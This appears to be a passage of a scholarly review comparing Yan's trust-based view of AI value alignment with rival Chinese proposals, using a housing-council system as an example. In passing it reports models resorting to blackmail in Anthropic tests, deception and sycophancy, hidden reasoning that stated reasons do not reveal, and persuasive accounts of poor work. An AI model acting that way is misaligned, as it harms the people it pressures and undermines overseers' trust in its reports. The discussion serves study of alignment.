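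Publication helps because outsiders can hold a company to what it has written, but they still had no say in writing it. Yan's principle could support the stronger claim that people who live with a system's decisions should have a say in its values because the chain ends with them. The abstract doesn't go that far, and without a claim like that, "humans" could mean only the humans who own the system.

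### Do the values carry over?

Even well-chosen values may not carry over to new situations, and the 2026 evidence on this is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas, and its conduct also improved in dilemmas where it had to act itself. This worked as well as training on cases like the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment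 training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test failed to improve results on separate audits. Developers can build in values to some extent, but success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on another, which supports Yan's preference for an alliance that people keep under review.

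### Could an engineer apply the standard?

Engineers are best at fixing failures they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, among them deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This was possible because public benchmarks exist for these failures, but none exists for whether an AI deserves moral trust.

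Song and Hu's scale for value trust would be a bad substitute, since an engineer who trained a model to raise the score would soon find that flattery works. The tracking and tracing conditions that Wang and Liu borrow are more practical, because an auditor can check whether the council kept records and whether a named official understood the system. Checking the model's motives is harder and may be getting more so. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a model's stated reasons reveal less about why it acted.

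Alienated alignment may be the easiest part of Yan's account to test, although Yan doesn't propose a test. Officers could judge 200 old housing files before the council switches the system on, then judge them again a year later without seeing the system's rankings. If they agreed with the system on 120 files the first time and 170 the second, and nobody had changed the system in between, all of the added agreement would have come from changes in the officers' judgments. They might have learned something from the system or stopped thinking for themselves, and the council would have to ask them for their reasons to find out which.

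## How does Yan's view differ from others in the Chinese debate?

Chinese philosophers disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and some doubt that alignment is the right goal. Yan wants moral trust between people to set the standard. Others propose mutual recognition between people and machines, good reasons, or a higher rule for revising values. Most of them agree with Yan that developers can't align AI just by copying a finished list of human values into it, so they mainly disagree about what should replace the list.

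### Symbiosis in place of alignment

Xia separates two problems that are both called alignment. A limited AI may fail people because it doesn't understand what they mean, while a superintelligence may understand them and still pursue its own purposes. Xia uses "alignment" only for the first problem and argues that current methods can't solve it.

The argument relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb, and the battery and the bomb are on the same cart. The first robot pulls out the cart with the bomb still on it. A second robot works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still working out trivial ones. A third tries to sort the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, but there are so many that it also runs out of time. Following Hubert Dreyfus, Xia holds that people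 avoid this problem because they have bodies with needs, so some facts matter to them from the start. A machine would therefore need a fragile body to grasp human values. But such a machine would also form its own values, which might be hostile to people.

Xia responds to that danger with "value symbiosis" (价值共生), which has two principles. Under mutual benefit, people and machines each do better when the other flourishes. Two species that compete for the same niche may not both survive, so Xia suggests giving machines different habitats and jobs, such as deserts and dangerous work, and making each side depend on the other for something. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts that the other's values and identity have worth in themselves. Xia adds this principle because material interests don't explain every conflict, as religious wars show.

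This is a serious attempt to work out how to hold a much stronger partner to an agreement, a problem Yan's "alliance" left open, but it probably doesn't succeed. Xia suggests that people could supply electricity, which a superintelligence could presumably learn to generate. Xia therefore adds that designers must not let it control the production of every resource or become more general than people. But a machine within those limits would hardly be a superintelligence, and somebody would have to enforce the limits.

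Xia's case against alignment is also outdated. Today's language models have no bodies, yet they usually understand that nobody wants the bomb. The model that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests understood people well enough to find leverage over them. If machines can understand human values without having needs of their own, there is less reason to build machines with such needs, which symbiosis is supposed to make safe.

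Yan and Xia agree that alignment can't just mean that machines copy people. The title of a 2024 article on deceptive alignment by Yan and Li Yang even goes from "intention" to "symbiosis", which is Xia's word. But Yan and Xia disagree about the place of human beings. Xia describes alignment as a humanist project and symbiosis as a posthumanist one, in which human values keep changing along with technology. Yan and Li's baseline is protecting what makes humans human, which puts them on the humanist side. The disagreement may be smaller for today's systems, since Xia doesn't choose between the two approaches and says they suit different stages of the technology.

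### Reasons in place of values

An AI system could have excellent values and still act wrongly. Li Yaming (2025), in *"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?*, traces this problem to value alignment's assumption that right action follows from good values. Philosophers have disputed this assumption since the early twentieth century, when G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined. Li Yaming argues that the assumption can't explain what value is, has trouble accounting for duties, and can't show why an action might be valuable in itself. The alternative is to explain value in terms of rightness, and rightness in terms of reasons.

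Suppose the housing council promised a flat to the family that has waited six years, and then another family became homeless. A system that only adds up good outcomes would value the promise only for the good that keeping it would do. On Li Yaming's approach, the promise is itself a reason to give the first family the flat. The second family's need is also a reason, and may be the stronger one, but the system must still take the promise into account.

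On the reading of Yan given earlier, Yan and Li Yaming both think that having values involves more than having preferences. But Li Yaming looks for the standard in the reasons for or against an action, and Yan in a relation between people.

*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* (2026) replies to both Xia and Li Yaming. It argues that symbiosis and reason alignment build ethics from the bottom up, and that neither can replace a norm that governs the whole design. It proposes the norm that a way for people and machines to live together should be one that everyone could adopt. Any particular goal or behaviour falls short of this norm and is open to revision, but whoever revises it must give the fullest possible reasons. The paper then treats symbiosis and reason alignment as parts of value alignment.

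This has an advantage over a fixed list because it gives a system a way to respond when its values turn out to be wrong. If the council's system proposed to stop counting years on the waiting list, it would have to consider whether people and machines everywhere could live with that change, and then defend it. The difficulty is deciding who judges the defence. AI systems are already good at writing persuasive accounts of poor work, so a duty to give reasons could favour the machine over the people the duty is supposed to protect. Yan's principle, at least in outline, makes a person answerable for accepting the revision, which the 2026 reply does not.

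### People who align with machines

Sun and Wang describe a "reverse value alignment", in which people adapt to AI, in three stages. First, people accept an opaque system as aligned when it only appears to be. Then they gradually hand over their judgment, for example by learning to phrase their thoughts in the way a chatbot handles best. In the last stage, which Sun and Wang call reverse colonisation, people give priority to whatever resembles the machine's way of thinking and neglect what it can't calculate. All of this can happen without any machine intending it. Sun and Wang compare it to Hegel's master, who becomes dependent on the servant while keeping the title of master.

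This is very close to Yan's alienated alignment, and it describes the steps in more detail. The evidence is thin, though. Sun and Wang cite research in which fine-tuning a model on code led to wide-ranging misconduct. That shows how fragile a model's values are, but it isn't evidence about the values of its users. A before-and-after comparison of officers' judgments, like the one with the 200 housing files, would be better.

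Their remedy is a framework with two subjects, people and AI, in place of one. In it, people would grant AI equal standing, give it a body so that it could learn values as people do, and limit its life. The last proposal is the most concrete. Sun and Wang suggest a decay function that gradually reduces a system's performance or the weight of its decisions. They give no formula, but for the council it could be

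w(t) = w₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where w₀ is the weight on the system's rating at the start, t is the time in years and h is the time it takes for the weight to halve. If w₀ is 0.8 and h is two years, the weight falls to 0.2 after four years, and officers have to judge for themselves again. That could work against alienation, but applicants would pay for it if the system had been more accurate than the officers.

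### Preconceptions and bias

In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* (The Philosophical Challenge that the "Alignment Problem" Poses to DeepSeek), Xu Yingjin (2025) asks how an AI could respect different cultures without also respecting their prejudices. Xu likens the two main approaches to Chinese dynasties. DeepSeek resembles the decentralised Zhou because users can download and retrain its model. This lets local values survive, but users can also remove the safety measures. ChatGPT resembles the centralised Qin because one company sets the same values for everyone.

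Xu proposes a middle way based on the difference between a preconception and a bias. People form preconceptions when they sort unfamiliar information into simple categories to save effort. A bias is a preconception that someone keeps despite striking evidence against it. Preconceptions can be useful. Xu cites research in which German students judged the size of American cities by how famous they were, and did better than American students. By these definitions, "Couriers are always in a hurry" is a harmless preconception in a system that can accurately describe a picture of a patient, polite courier. It becomes a bias if the system still describes him as rushed.

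The definition is useful because it can be tested. It also gives trust a role that Xu doesn't emphasise. Xu explains that a few counterexamples can overturn a preconception if they come from a credible source, such as a parent or teacher. Suppose someone has heard 20 rumours against a stranger, each with a weight of 1, and then two of their friends who know the stranger vouch for him, each with a weight of 15. The evidence for him outweighs the rumours by 30 to 20. A person who trusts nobody would find it hard to correct a prejudice this way, which is another reason for Yan to protect trust between people.

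But a system can update perfectly and still treat someone unfairly. If tenants from one district fall behind on rent more often, the council's system might mark down every applicant from that district, including a woman who has never missed a payment. The statistics are correct, so the belief about the district isn't a bias in Xu's sense, but she has a moral complaint about how the council uses it. Yan's standard covers her complaint better than Xu's does.

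Xu also concludes that large language models can't make the distinction and that AI needs a different architecture, with memory and belief revision built in. The argument for this is weak. It relies partly on a 2024 report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time, but later models can take in whole novels. In one test, Xu posed as an unmarried woman with a good income and no hurry to marry, and asked DeepSeek whether she should follow her parents' wishes and marry soon. Xu took its individualistic answer as a sign of Western liberal values, but the answer may have just followed what the woman said she wanted.

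### Should people alone anchor the relation?

Yan makes people both the start and the end of the trust chain. Sun and Wang want people to share with AI the authority to interpret the world and to build "two-way trust" (双向信任) with it. Their article ends with the hope that people will rediscover what makes humans human within the two-subject structure, whereas Yan and Li treat what makes humans human as the baseline from which alignment has to start.

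The practical difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Sun and Wang would close gaps in responsibility by including AI in the chain of social responsibility and making it subject to supervision and even sanctions. This could easily widen the gaps, because a council that wrongly refused a family could announce that it had sanctioned the system, and no official would have to explain anything. Yan's principle is better here. Sun and Wang's second subject also has much less power than the name suggests. They grant that AI's equal standing exists only as an idea, and people would impose all the limits they propose on its life, abilities, resources and influence.

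A two-sided relation would also need something to hold it together. Gan and Peng offer the most exact rule for one, which they call "natural justice". Each party treats similar dealings with anyone involved as rounds of one long game. It cooperates first, then rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal, and makes amends if it was the one who cheated. In the simplest version, a self-interested party has reason to cooperate when

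g < δ × c

where g is what it gains by cheating once, c is what the punishment in the next round costs it, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it cares about that round. If g is 10, c is 20 and δ is 0.9, cheating doesn't pay, since 18 is more than 10. If the cheater is so powerful that punishment costs it only 5, cheating pays, which is the same weakness that Yan's alliance had. Gan and Peng can reply that developers would train the AI to value the rule for its own sake, but then its good conduct depends on the people who trained it, as Yan would expect.

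The most important evidence would be about whether AI systems have interests of their own. On Xia's theory, values come from having a fragile life to maintain, so today's language models have no values for people to recognise. That could change, and "anchor" would then cover both who has to answer for the system and whose interests count. These are separate questions, since people answer for how they treat animals and the animals' interests still count. Evidence that machines can suffer would count against Yan's claim that the chain ends with people much more than against the claim that it starts with them.

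### Trust, reasons or recognition?

The rival standards can lead to different judgments of the same system. The council's system might give sound reasons for every decision, but with no official who understands them or will defend them. The decisions may then all be right by Li Yaming's standard, while by Yan's something important is missing. Honest officials might instead explain themselves patiently but rely on a bad argument. Applicants may then be right to trust the officials' good faith, even though the flat goes to the wrong family.

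Anthropic's blackmail experiments support using reasons to train a model, but they aren't a clean test of Li Yaming's theory, because the reasoning in the training examples was also about the model's values. The experiments also don't show that a system can safely be judged by the reasons it states, since it can state reasons it doesn't act on.

Recognition has a similar problem. A developer can train a model to produce statements that it respects everyone's way of life, and it can produce them without respecting anyone's. Xia anticipates this by requiring shared norms. For example, people can recognise someone's achievement as a poet only if they share a culture in which poetry matters. This is a good condition, but nobody has yet shown how to check that a machine meets it.

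Li Yaming probably has the better account of what makes a decision right, and Yan of who should be allowed to make it. Trust depends on reasons, because an official who ignored good reasons wouldn't deserve it. But someone at the council still has to weigh those reasons and decide between a promise and an urgent need in a way that the losing family can accept.

### Yan's place in the debate

Few of these authors engage with Yan's argument about trust. Sun and Wang cite two articles Yan co-wrote. They use the one with Li Yang to support the remark that people adapt to new technology more often than technology adapts to people. They use the other, a 2025 article with Song Shengnan on AI in physical bodies, for a list of ways such systems need to be aligned. Neither citation concerns trust, and they do not cite the 2024 article on trust and alignment. The psychologists Qi, Chen and colleagues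 do cite one of the 2019 articles on trust.

Xia and Xu do not cite Yan. Xia's omission of Yan's 2024 article means little, because the journal received Xia's manuscript in March 2024 and Yan's article came out in that year's sixth issue. A handful of reference lists is also too little evidence to measure influence.

Yan's institutional standing is easier to document. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng's team released a Fudan report on superintelligence that lists Yan among its eleven advisers but not in its twelve-person writing group. The layout suggests that Yan was one of nine "expert advisers"; the other two were science advisers. The adviser profile describes Yan as chief expert of a major Ministry of Education project on the philosophical foundations of data ethics, which is probably the ministry project that supported the 2024 article. It also lists senior posts in the national ethics society's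 science and technology ethics committee and in Shanghai's society for the dialectics of nature. Yan was more directly involved in an earlier report, *ASI: Minority Report*, and is listed as a co-author of it in the 2026 report. The team released the earlier report at the Shanghai Forum in April 2025, where Yan also spoke about superalignment.

The 2026 report proposes that people and superintelligent machines live under a contract they can revise. In its technical plan, an AI system compares its own prediction errors with those of a reference model and adds up the differences:

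friction = Σ (error of the system − error of the reference model)

When the total prediction error passes a set threshold, a second program looks for conflicting rules, such as a duty to save a life and a ban on entering a home. If it can't reconcile them, the system stops and passes the case to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee is a good idea, but prediction error is a poor alarm because it shows how unfamiliar a case is rather than whether it is morally difficult. A housing system trained on years of decisions that put single men last would easily predict the next such decision and raise no alarm.

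The committee fits Yan's principle that people should have the final say. Another chapter of the same report is hard to reconcile with that principle, because it gives a superintelligence a vote in revising the contract that counts as much as the vote of a person who has refused all enhancement by AI.
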